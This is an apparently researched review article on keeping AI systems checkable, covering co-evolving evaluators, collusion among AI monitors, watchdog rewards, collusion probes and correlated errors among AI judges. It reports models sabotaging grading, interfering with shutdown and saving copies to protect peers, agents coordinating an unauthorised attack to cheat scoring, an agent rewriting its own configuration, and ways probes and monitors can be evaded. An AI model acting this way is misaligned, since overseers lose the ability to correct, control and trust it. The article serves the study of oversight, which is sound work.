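To keep a challenger from winning on a few lucky answers, the comparison on the anchor uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, which the true accuracy should exceed with about 95% probability. An evaluator that was right in 9 of 10 cases gets an estimate of 64%, while one that was right in 80 of 100 gets about 73%.

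Erasing the old scores lets the new evaluator influence the ranking of agents. In a run that kept them, the ranking hardly changed after a replacement, because agents that had scored well under the old evaluator stayed ahead. Rescoring everything often would take a lot of computation, so each checkpoint comes after about twice as many evaluations as the last. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, the system then repeats at most about 24,600 scores, compared with about 75 million if it repeated all earlier scores after every evaluation.

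### How much a replacement can lose

If the system could measure every evaluator exactly on the anchor, a replacement would always be an improvement. Estimates contain errors, so Iacob and colleagues prove a weaker result. Let Q be an evaluator's true score on the anchor, and suppose that each estimate is within η (eta) of it. Then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

The worst case is when the old evaluator's score is underestimated and the challenger's is overestimated. If η is 3 percentage points, an old evaluator with a true score of 80% could be measured at 77%, and a challenger with a true score of 75% at 78%. The challenger would win, and the system would lose five points. The system can never lose more than six points in one replacement, but losses can add up if the estimates change between checkpoints.

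The researchers sometimes add an "adversarial pool" to the anchor, made up of AI-written work that an earlier evaluator accepted. New evaluators then gain points for rejecting it. Changing the pool changes the target, so the bound needs another term:

Q(new, new pool) ≥ Q(old, old pool) − 2η − δ

where δ (delta) is the most that the change of pool can alter any evaluator's score. The pool counts for a quarter of the total, so δ could in principle be as large as 25 points. In that case, the formula alone promises very little.

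Even the simpler bound covers only an evaluator's performance on the anchor. The evaluator may judge new work less well, and the coding experiments suggest that the difference can be large.

### A better coder with a poor reviewer

The team tested the system on DeepSWE, a set of difficult software tasks, using GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning setting. A code reviewer evolved alongside the coder, and its verdicts supplemented software tests. The best coder completed 82.1% of the tasks kept back for the final test, compared with 75.0% for the best coder from a search without an evolving evaluator.

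There were only 28 such tasks, so the scores were 23 and 21. When both coders used the highest reasoning setting in the comparison, the lead fell to one task. On Polyglot, an easier set of 166 programming exercises, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three exercises. The new system found its Polyglot coder with less computation, but any of these leads could be partly luck.

The reviewer's record casts doubt on its contribution to the DeepSWE result. The system replaced its reviewer three times before it produced the best coder, and the reviewer's anchor score rose each time. Yet every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the faulty patches (proposed code changes) it reviewed during the search. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such lenient reviewers gave the search almost no information.

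Work on the reviewer may have helped the coder in another way. Of the accepted edits that changed code, 83% affected parts that both used. An edit meant to improve the reviewer could therefore improve the coder too, even if the reviewer's verdicts were of little use.

The last reviewer was better at telling faulty patches from working ones. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the faulty ones, down from 85%, but only 47% of the working ones, down from 89%. With this reviewer, the company with the payment software would catch many more faults but send back more than half of its good changes.

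### Papers that AI reviewers accept

There is no automatic test of whether a scientific paper is good, so the evolving evaluator provides the only score here. The anchor was a set of human-written papers and the decisions human reviewers made on them. Four AI reviewers then judged 100 papers from each of the writing agents.

| AI reviewer | Accepted from the fixed-evaluator writer | Accepted from the co-evolved writer |
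|---|---|---|
| A fixed reviewer from Sakana | 1% | 5% |
| One from an earlier self-improving system | 12% | 40% |
| One from the search without an evolving evaluator | 64% | 86% |
| The Red Queen Gödel Machine's own | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

With the same amount of search, the co-evolved writer averaged 38.8%. Excluding the system's own reviewer, the average acceptance rate of the other three still rises from about 26% to 44%, though their individual rates on the same papers ranged from 5% to 86%. The result shows that the new writer is better at satisfying AI reviewers in general, but no human experts assessed the quality of its papers.

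The result was weaker for mathematical proofs. The co-evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7 from three AI graders, compared with 4.07 for a system that researchers had designed by hand. But one of those graders had evolved with the prover, and the other two scored the co-evolved prover slightly lower than the hand-designed system, at 4.03 versus 4.08.

In paper reviewing, the search without an evolving evaluator also produced a biased reviewer, which accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as papers by people. To correct such leniency, Iacob and colleagues took the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and added them to the adversarial pool. The reviewer that won under this new rule accepted 32% of the papers by people and 29% to 31% of the AI-written ones.

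Its decisions matched the human reviewers' 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the more lenient reviewer. It had also become too strict with human papers, because half of them had been good enough to accept. Equal acceptance rates also do not show that its decisions about AI-written papers are right, because those papers had no human labels and the pool rewards a reviewer for rejecting all of them, including any good ones.

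### From better agents to safer ones

Iacob and colleagues built their system to make agents more capable, and they consider the work preliminary, according to the University of Cambridge. To use it for safety, developers would need an anchor of labelled safety failures. METR's dataset of agents' misconduct could be a start, although its sandbagging cases are artificial.

Such an anchor would pass its labellers' mistakes on to the evaluators. Iacob and colleagues warn that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, and that even a good one limits them to the distinctions in its labels. Their anchors for papers and proofs depended on human judgement.

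They also did not test agents that deliberately try to mislead the evaluator. The writing agents learned to win acceptance, but nothing in the experiment gave an agent a reason to weaken its future evaluators. A deceptive evaluator could pass the anchor if it recognised the test cases, judged them correctly and was lenient on everything else. The system hides the anchor's results from the agent that edits the code, which makes this harder but does not rule it out.

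### Safety by induction

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R²AI*, a position paper, propose building safety into the whole process of improvement. They call this "safe-by-coevolution", and its argument has the form of a proof by induction:

1. The first system is verifiably within a safety margin.
2. If a system is within the margin, its next upgrade will be too.
3. Every later system is therefore within the margin.

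Feedback, continued training and attacks in a simulated "safety wind tunnel" are supposed to make the second step true. A fast model would respond to dangers at once, while a slower one would reason about them and check the results. Over time, the fast model would learn what the slow one had worked out. The system would also set warning levels for when capability starts to outpace safety, and absolute limits for irreversible harm.

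Sun and colleagues expect some dangers to exceed what these safeguards can handle. When that happens, their reset rule is to stop development, redefine the margin, rebuild a verified system from the parts that people still trust, and restart the induction from that system. The rule is sensible, but by including it they concede that the second step can fail.

The argument depends on measuring the margin after every upgrade. If developers only check that each version looks no worse than the last, small errors can build up. With a measurement error of half a point, each upgrade could lose a full point unnoticed, and ten upgrades could use up a ten-point margin. Testing every version against the same fixed limit keeps the errors from accumulating.

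A fixed limit is useful only if the test still covers the ways the new system could fail. A complete set of test lists can show whether one of Hillis's sorting networks always sorts correctly, but a language model's result depends on which attacks the test includes. GPT-Red rarely succeeded against GPT-5.6 in the repeated competition, but did much better with the attacks and tasks that the researchers had held back. Neither result measures how far the model is from the worst possible failure, as the safety margin would have to.

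Some wrong approvals are also likely, because even a small risk at each upgrade adds up, as in the half-life that Engels and colleagues calculated. The reset rule helps only if someone notices the failure while it can still be reversed. Sun and colleagues, who took their idea from the immune system, acknowledge that living systems can survive many failures, whereas a single failure of an advanced AI might be permanent.

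### Overseers for systems that keep inventing

The measurement problem is hardest for open-ended systems, which keep producing new kinds of ideas, programs or behaviour without a fixed goal. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that passing a safety check at one time says little about what such a system will do later. They express this with an estimate of risk, R, and a limit, ε:

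R(earlier output) ≤ ε, but R(later output) > ε

Two incidents with OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own accounts, show how this can happen without an attack. One agent had been told to ask before deleting emails. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the contents and lost that instruction, and the agent began deleting its user's inbox. Another agent scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Both agents could have passed a check on the first day.

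The definition of open-endedness that Sheth and colleagues use also explains why the overseer has to keep learning. It requires a system's outputs to be both novel and learnable. Novel means that an observer who stops learning will always meet later outputs that are harder to predict. Learnable means that an observer who has seen more of the system's history predicts its later outputs better than one who has seen less. A fixed overseer therefore falls behind, while one that keeps learning at least predicts the system better than its earlier self would.

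However, an overseer that improves may still not be good enough. If its chance of anticipating a dangerous output would have been 10% without further learning, raising that to 20% meets the condition, but the overseer still misses four in five such outputs. Sheth and colleagues want researchers to address these risks before people deploy such systems widely, with guidance and constraints that change as the systems do.

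An anchor that never changes has the same weakness as an overseer that has stopped learning. The company with the payment software could keep its old test cases, to keep the reviewer accurate on them, and add new faults as engineers find them in the latest code. The engineers would have to label each new case correctly, which they could do for a double refund but not for a fault in code that none of them understands.

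## Would the systems check one another or side with one another?

A code reviewer that learns from every new fault is still useless if it covers for the system that wrote the code. Collusion means that systems meant to check each other work together to undermine the check. Writers on AI have debated for decades whether advanced systems would collude, but researchers have only recently begun to test it.

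### Rivals that gain by exposing each other

People have always had to deal with others who were cleverer and less scrupulous. A client who can't see through a brilliant, dishonest lawyer can hire another lawyer, who is paid to find the lies. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, argues that fair competition of this kind is the only thing that has ever worked, and gives markets, democracy, science, courts and sports as examples.

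Brin wants the strongest AI systems to have separate, lasting identities so that they can compete with each other and each be held accountable for what it does. They would earn computer memory, processing time or other resources by exposing each other's faults. Systems that grew more powerful while behaving well could also reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, which would keep any of them from outgrowing the competition. Brin admits this last part could be tricky.

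Brin also expects some systems to cheat, and agrees with a reader who warned that rivalry between AIs needs rules and referees. It is hard to say who could referee systems more able than any person. Brin hopes the systems will see the benefits of fair competition and find better ways to achieve them, but the rivalry was meant to avoid the need to rely on their good sense.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has suggested an "AI Leviathan", a group of many AI agents that together restrain any agent that threatens the rest. The name refers to Thomas Hobbes's 1651 argument that people can escape constant conflict by submitting to a common power. An agent that rebelled would face the combined strength of the group, so the check could work even if that agent were far more able than any person. But the group would also concentrate a great deal of power, and if its members turned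 against people, nobody might be strong enough to stop them.

### Many systems with little in common

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, objects to treating "the AIs" as a single side. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he revives an argument that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish around 1990. He argues that systems that don't share people's goals have no particular reason to share each other's, so designers can get trustworthy answers from a group of systems even if they can't trust any single member.

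In his plan, no single system runs a large task. Several systems compete to propose plans, and others compete to find problems in them. People use this advice to choose a plan, specialised agents carry it out in small steps, and further systems monitor budgets and deadlines. Many of these would be question-answering systems that treat each question as a new problem. Such systems have no lasting goals, so they would have little to gain from a long-term plot.

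Drexler also argues that a plot becomes harder as more systems have to join it, especially if a single defector can ruin it. For example, a deceptive answer might have to get past ten critics with different training, any of which could expose it. He says developers have ordinary reasons to build this way, because varied proposals and independent critics also produce better answers.

Brin and Drexler both rely on competition, but they want nearly opposite kinds of competitor. Brin's systems need a lasting identity so they can earn rewards and build a record. For Drexler, one condition that helps collusion is repeated dealings in which each party can see what the others did. A system with a long memory and a reputation can be held responsible for its past, but it can also learn which rivals will keep collusion secret.

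### The case for a joint bargain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that systems capable enough to matter would probably collude. Their *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* (2025) compares the situation to a city of warring sociopaths governed by a few children, who use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. The arrangement works only until the sociopaths are strong enough to take the chest.

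AI systems could side with one another against humans without liking each other or wanting the same things. They would only need a way to divide human resources that left each of them better off than serving humans would. Any reward humans offered a system for informing on the others would come out of those same resources, so humans could never offer more than the systems could seize together.

The systems would be most tempted to side with one another when their work was about to succeed. Suppose people use untrustworthy AI systems to work out how to build a trustworthy superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Once it exists, the untrustworthy systems will never have another chance to take control, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to search especially hard for a way to cooperate just before then.

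They also doubt that adding systems makes the problem easier. The monitors have to be capable enough to understand every trick, but not so capable that people need to worry about them too. If a monitor catches a system cheating, people still have to know how to fix it.

The argument that the systems would collude depends on premises about their goals, their communication and their trust in each other. Drexler answers each premise, but each of his answers has a weakness.

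| Premise | Drexler's answer | Difficulty with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals:** each system prefers the result of the plot to its ordinary work | Give systems different training and opposed roles, and use them for single questions | Systems with different goals can still divide the gains, and companies want agents that pursue long tasks |
| **Communication:** the systems can agree on a plan without people noticing | Let each system exchange information with only a few others, through narrow channels | Yudkowsky and Soares point out that models can already exchange secret messages, even when developers trained them separately |
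| **Trust:** each system expects the others to keep the bargain | Use models that don't remember earlier rounds, see little of each other's actions and know little about their general situation | Copies of one model may be able to predict each other without any shared history |

Much therefore depends on whether developers keep to Drexler's conditions. They often don't now, for example when a company has the same model write and review its code. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest for systems that could already overpower their overseers. It is less persuasive as an objection to using weaker systems, under tight restrictions, to check each other now.

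### Twenty systems that could report a plot

Suppose 20 systems learn of a plot that any one of them could stop by reporting it, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they are copies that always make the same decision, they all report or none does, and the chance of silence is 90%.

| How the 20 systems decide | Chance that nobody reports the plot |
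|---|---|
| Independently | 12% |
| In four groups of five copies | 66% |
| All alike | 90% |

Doubling the number of systems to 40 would cut the chance that all of them stay silent to 1.5% if they were independent, but would make no difference if they were copies. Drexler's argument from large numbers therefore depends on his argument from variety.

Copying also means that informers need larger rewards. Suppose a system earns 1 point for reporting the plot, V points if the plot succeeds, and nothing if another system reports it first. A system that stays silent gets the V points only if the other 19 stay silent too. If each of them has an independent 10% chance of reporting, all 19 stay silent about 14% of the time. Staying silent then has the higher expected score only if V is more than about 7.4.

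A copy that knows the others will do whatever it does also knows they will stay silent if it does, so it gains by staying silent whenever V is more than 1. Expecting silence from the others can also help to keep systems that aren't copies silent. If each system thinks there is only a 1% chance that any given one of the other 19 will report, it expects all 19 to stay silent about 83% of the time, so it gains by staying silent whenever V is more than about 1.2.

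These figures show where Brin disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. A modest reward can break up a plot when its members are varied and suspicious of each other. But if success means taking control of everything, V may be larger than any reward people can offer.

### Rewarding AI watchdogs

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, examine how a developer could argue that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One possible argument is that the systems have too much to lose by trying. It assumes that a system's choices follow its expected reward closely enough for the developer to predict them. Such a system should behave if

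D > S × (1 − p) + C × p

where D is the value to the system of behaving normally, S is the value of a successful attempt, C is the value of being caught, and p is the chance of being caught. Developers can make normal behaviour more rewarding, make success less valuable, make the penalty worse, or catch more attempts.

Clymer and colleagues give the example of a system that cares only about a score between 0 and 1. It gets 0.9 for behaving and 0 if caught misbehaving. Even if undetected misconduct earned a perfect 1, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of being caught were below 10%. The 20 independent systems would have an 88% chance of catching it, far more than needed to deter it. The 20 copies would have exactly a 10% chance, so misconduct could earn an average score of 0.9, the same as behaving.

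To raise p, Clymer and colleagues suggest using AI "watchdogs" that monitor both the working systems and each other. A watchdog earns a reward if it convincingly shows that another system attempted something unacceptable, and receives a penalty for an unjustified report. Without the penalty, it could earn rewards by accusing everyone. If the reward and penalty are equal, a watchdog gains on average by reporting whenever it is more than 50% sure that it can prove its case. If the penalty is nine times the reward, it has to be more than 90% sure.

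The scheme mainly requires that people can reliably verify the accusations and that the watchdogs and workers don't coordinate to get higher rewards. Reliable verification is hard when the evidence is as long and confusing as the records METR's investigators had to read. A watchdog that discovers a real plot but can't prove it to a person does best by saying nothing.

For the second condition, Clymer and colleagues suggest training the systems to have unrelated goals and arranging the work so that a harmful plot would need many participants. They think developers could do this without major research advances, but rate the resulting safety argument as only moderately strong. That argument depends on developers being right about what the systems want. A system that wants control of much of the world rather than a high score might accept almost any risk of being caught. Strongly superhuman systems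 might also escape the incentives altogether.

Developers would find it hard to test the scheme at full scale. They can train one system to misbehave and see whether their controls stop it, but it would be much harder to train a thousand systems to try to take over a simulated company together. If many systems failed at once, developers would also have little time to respond.

People can be unreliable monitors too. In an informal survey of thirty people by Clymer and colleagues, 17% said they would not report a misbehaving AI that had threatened to make them suffer later.

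### Scoring one system's report against another's

The watchdog scheme needs a person to settle each accusation. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows that a designer can sometimes do without that person by comparing the systems' reports. In mechanism design, a branch of economics, researchers look for rules, such as those of an auction, that lead self-interested people to do what the designer wants.

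One of their examples works as follows if we apply it to code review. Half of all changes are safe, and neither of two AI reviewers notices anything wrong with them. The other half contain a fault that exactly one reviewer notices, and each is equally likely to be the one. Both reviewers would rather approve everything. Each scores points that depend on both reports:

| A reviewer's report | Other reviewer reports no fault | Other reviewer reports a fault |
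|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

A reviewer that has noticed a fault knows that the other reviewer has not noticed one. If the other is honest, the first earns 1 point for reporting the fault and 7/9 of a point for hiding it. A reviewer that has noticed nothing thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other has noticed nothing either. It earns an average of 5/9 of a point for reporting that it found no fault and 1/3 for inventing one. Honesty therefore earns an extra 2/9 of a point in both cases.

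A second part of the reward cancels each reviewer's preference for approving changes. If lying has other benefits, the designer can multiply all the points until honesty is worth more than lying, because a reward in training is only a number that they can increase freely.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that such scores can bring about any behaviour the systems are capable of. But the proof requires that the designer knows what each possible type of system believes about the others, that no two types have the same beliefs, and that the designer can make the rewards as large as necessary. The economists call the result a benchmark and expect practical schemes to need less detailed knowledge.

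The proof also assumes that each system decides for itself. If both reviewers agree never to report a fault, each earns 7/9 of a point every time (about 0.78), compared with an average of 0.67 for honesty, and every faulty change gets through. Either reviewer could earn 1 point by breaking the agreement, so two rivals that distrust each other might not keep it. Two copies that always make the same decision would keep it, because neither could break it alone. Bergemann and colleagues show only that honesty is one possible equilibrium, and they leave designing rules to deter collusion to future work.

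Bergemann and colleagues also use competition to correct two systems with opposite biases. Suppose two systems estimate the cost of a project, one inclined to overestimate it and the other to underestimate it by the same amount. The designer knows the biases are equal and opposite but not how large they are. Bergemann and colleagues design rewards that use the gap between the two estimates to work out the biases and cancel them. Simply penalising disagreement could lead both systems to give the same wrong figure. If each bias is $2 million, one version of these rewards reduces both errors to $200,000, and other versions can make them as small as the designer likes. This works only because the designer knows how the two biases are related. How to design such rewards without that knowledge is an open problem.

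### How much power to give a biased monitor

A monitor can also serve its own preferences without colluding. Bergemann and colleagues consider a weak monitor that can't do a stronger system's job but can observe that system's bias. The correct action is a number between 0 and 1, and only the stronger system has this information. Suppose the monitor's preferred action is 0.1 above the correct one. Their formulas give the following average squared errors, where lower is better for the person in charge.

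| What the monitor can do | Stronger system wants to go 0.3 too high | Stronger system is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the system or impose a fixed action | 0.090 | 0 |
| Limit the actions the system can choose | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Set the system's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A more powerful monitor is better able to correct a badly biased system, but it can also push an unbiased system towards its own preference. A developer therefore needs some idea of how biased both systems are before deciding how much power to give the monitor.

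Bergemann and colleagues show how to avoid this problem if the developer knows a limit on the monitor's bias. The monitor chooses from a menu of rewards, one for each bias the stronger system might have. If it picks the wrong one, the stronger system will sometimes take an extreme action, and the monitor would lose far more from that than it would gain from a small shift in its favour. The monitor therefore does best to be truthful, and the stronger system does exactly what the person wants. However, the developer would have to leave the extreme action available, and a monitor that misjudged the stronger system's bias could trigger it by accident. The model also does not allow for the possibility that the two systems make a private deal.

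### Do models protect or report each other?

Current models sometimes protect each other without being rewarded for it. Researchers at the University of California told models about their past dealings with another model, then gave them an ordinary task, such as grading that model's work, that could lead to its shutdown. According to *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested sometimes acted to protect the other model, although nobody had asked them to. They introduced errors into their work, interfered with the shutdown process, pretended to comply, or tried to save a copy of the other model.

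The models protected even those they recognised as uncooperative, but they protected cooperative ones more often. The rate reached 99% in the most extreme case. A company that uses one model to decide whether another is good enough to keep could therefore receive a false assessment, even if the two models have never made an agreement.

The reasons are unclear. The researchers suggest that models may be copying a human instinct to protect others, may dislike causing harm to any agent, or may feel "something resembling AI solidarity" (Fortune, 2026). When other researchers replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would be fired, the four models they tested protected the person about as much. This makes a special loyalty among AI systems less likely. But an overseer reluctant to harm anyone can still give misleading reports.

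These experiments tested one-sided favouritism, which doesn't require the bargain that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did cooperate. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 used the unauthorised message board and about 700 went on to join the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks, so they shared an interest in finding a way to cheat the scoring. Some risked spoiling their own results by taking part in experiments to get information for the group.

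The incident fits Drexler's list of conditions fairly well. The agents had similar tasks, could communicate freely once they had found each other, and could see what others contributed. Their large numbers did not prevent cooperation, because the attack didn't need every agent to take part. The incident also shows that agents without a lasting, ambitious goal can collude if they are all stuck on the same kind of task. But their job was to solve security problems, not to watch each other, so we can't tell from the incident whether well-rewarded watchdogs would have reported it.

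Models have also colluded in experiments without being told to. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, cite a study in which language models that set prices settled on higher prices than competition would produce. They also cite evidence that forbidding collusion doesn't prevent it when it helps the models reach their goals. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, give an example of collusion between agents that review each other's work.

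There is much less evidence about whether models will report each other. Mohsin and Rahman let agents choose whether to join a plot, and some refused. But an agent that refuses without telling the overseers hasn't stopped the plot.

### Looking for collusion inside the models

If the systems won't report a plot, their developer may be able to detect it from their internal activity. As a language model reads and writes, it produces numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise patterns of activations that tend to go with a particular behaviour. Researchers had already used probes to detect deception by single models. Rose and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, used them on groups of models.

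They trained their probes on simulated committees in which some members secretly colluded. For each new group, they scored every agent and combined the scores, for example by checking whether a few agents stood apart from the rest. They tested the probes on quite different situations, including sabotaged code reviews and a game of blackjack with two secret partners.

The researchers measured success with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluding group a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In blackjack, the best method for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. AI monitors that could read only the conversation did badly. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when the researchers told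 it to look for suspicious behaviour. In another test, a Claude Sonnet model that had seen some examples of collusion caught only 11 of 20 cases.

The near-perfect scores are for whichever method turned out best for each model. No method was best on every task, and a company would have to choose one before it knew what kind of collusion to expect. The probes were less reliable when collusion had developed without instructions, which is also when reading the conversation helps least. In one set of 229 colluding groups, only two openly discussed what they were doing.

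Mohsin and Rahman suspected that such probes were detecting the instruction to collude rather than collusion itself. In the original tests, every colluding agent had received that instruction and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction alone. To separate the two, they added agents that received the same instruction but refused it.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe built by the Oxford team's method, colluders against refusers | 0.46 |
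| New probe trained to separate colluders from refusers | 1.00 |
| The same new probe with the instruction removed | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |
| Agents trained to have a collusive goal, with no instruction | 0.995 |

The Oxford team's method did no better than chance at telling colluders from refusers. The new probe told them apart perfectly, but it relied mostly on their instructions. The refusers' instructions included a note saying they had declined, which gave the probe another clue. Another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

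The last two tests are more encouraging. Agents in the free-choice test all received the same instruction, so the probe had to detect some sign of what each had decided. In the last test, the researchers trained the goal into the agents. The probes could still identify these agents, but may have detected some other trace of the training.

A rule that looked only at the committee members' votes scored 0.990, but it could not be used before the vote, when there was still time to stop the plot. Reading the public discussion beforehand helped little, since in 57% of attempts no colluder argued openly for the group's preferred outcome. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest groups, the best reader of the agents' public positions caught 5% of attempts, while the probe trained on free choices caught 45%.

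Developers can use probes on their own models, and anyone can use them on models whose internal settings are public. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its activations and would have to rely on the developer to run the probes. Probes may also become less reliable when the agents know about them. Both research teams cite an experiment in which colluding agents learned that a probe was monitoring them. The probe still ranked them as more suspicious than honest agents, but it caught fewer of them at a threshold set in advance. A developer would therefore have to test its threshold on agents that know about the probe, and retest it whenever the models change.

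## What if the checkers share the same blind spots?

A colluding reviewer detects a fault and hides it. A reviewer can also miss a fault, and other reviewers with similar training may miss it too. Correlated errors are mistakes that several checkers tend to make on the same cases. They require no plan, communication or shared goal, so the remedies for collusion do little against them. Rewards for reporting faults don't help when a reviewer detects none, and there is no plot for a probe to detect. But correlated errors are easier to study than collusion, because researchers can measure them with ordinary test questions.

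### Three reviewers that each miss one fault in ten

Suppose the company with the payment software has three AI reviewers, and each misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, all three miss a fault only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that in 30% of cases the three act as one, so that either all of them catch the fault or all of them miss it. In the other 70%, their errors are independent. The chance that all three miss a fault is then

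0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 3.07%

About 31 of every 1,000 faults get through instead of one. Each reviewer is as accurate as before, so the company could not find the problem by testing them one at a time.

| Number of reviewers | All miss the fault, if errors are independent | All miss the fault, if they err as one in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
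| 5 | 0.001% | 3.0% |

A second reviewer is still well worth having, but no number of further reviewers can bring the figure below 3%. Similarly, adding more copies that always stay silent together does not make it more likely that one will report a plot.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Two good models often agree because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore used results from two public leaderboards to look only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched 33% of the time. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time,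 compared with 13% for random errors.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but on Helm, accuracy mattered much more. The rate of shared errors was about two percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

These figures probably overstate the problem. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models, so 33% is a low baseline. If the answer key is wrong, every model that answered correctly is also counted as making the same error, which affects the most accurate models most.

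Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure called CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time, and they would pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their CAPA score is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Independent models score 0. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that are 49% and 51% sure of an answer count as nearly alike.

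Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. If the trend continues, AI checkers will share more blind spots as people come to rely on them more.

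Work since these two studies has found the same problem in much stronger models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

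All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel.

Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent judges would provide the same information:

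effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

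Human annotators did better by the same measure, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three sets. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings that most people rejected. But differences in difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

Using a different kind of judge may not remove shared blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared decision models with language-model judges and found that both tended to make the same mistakes. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. This could be due to shared training, or to unstated conventions among the human raters that every judge misread.

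### Why separate models err alike

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a common misconception can end up in all of them. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, which can pass on mistakes as well as skills. Companies also build new models on top of existing ones. On Helm, two related Meta models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, so a customer who used both for variety would have gained almost nothing. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no published connection between those two models.

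Such direct links cannot fully explain the trend, because Goel and colleagues found it between models from different developers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, so the later stages of training may contribute to it. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that changing the architecture (the basic design of the network) may not make models much more diverse.

When there are only a few suppliers, many organisations share the same blind spots. Kim, Garg and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated job market in which every firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms ranking people at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was about 20%. Some of these applicants may have been weak by any standard, but if one firm's model underrated a good applicant,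 other firms' models would often have done so too.

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that AI supervisors in a hierarchy can inherit the biases of the systems they monitor, because both represent the world in much the same way. Adding levels is therefore not enough. They recommend varied signals, several ways of observing the same work, and separate authority for different supervisors. Their paper is a conceptual taxonomy of risks and does not test these recommendations.

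Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, "requisite variety", or enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A thousand copies of one AI code reviewer can read far more code than one copy can, but they can't respond to a kind of fault that none of them notices. If most companies rent their reviewers from the same few suppliers, that fault could get through at all of those companies, even if every reviewer is honest.

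### Judges that prefer familiar work

An AI judge is likely to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade answers from 39 others without an answer key. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% correct against 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

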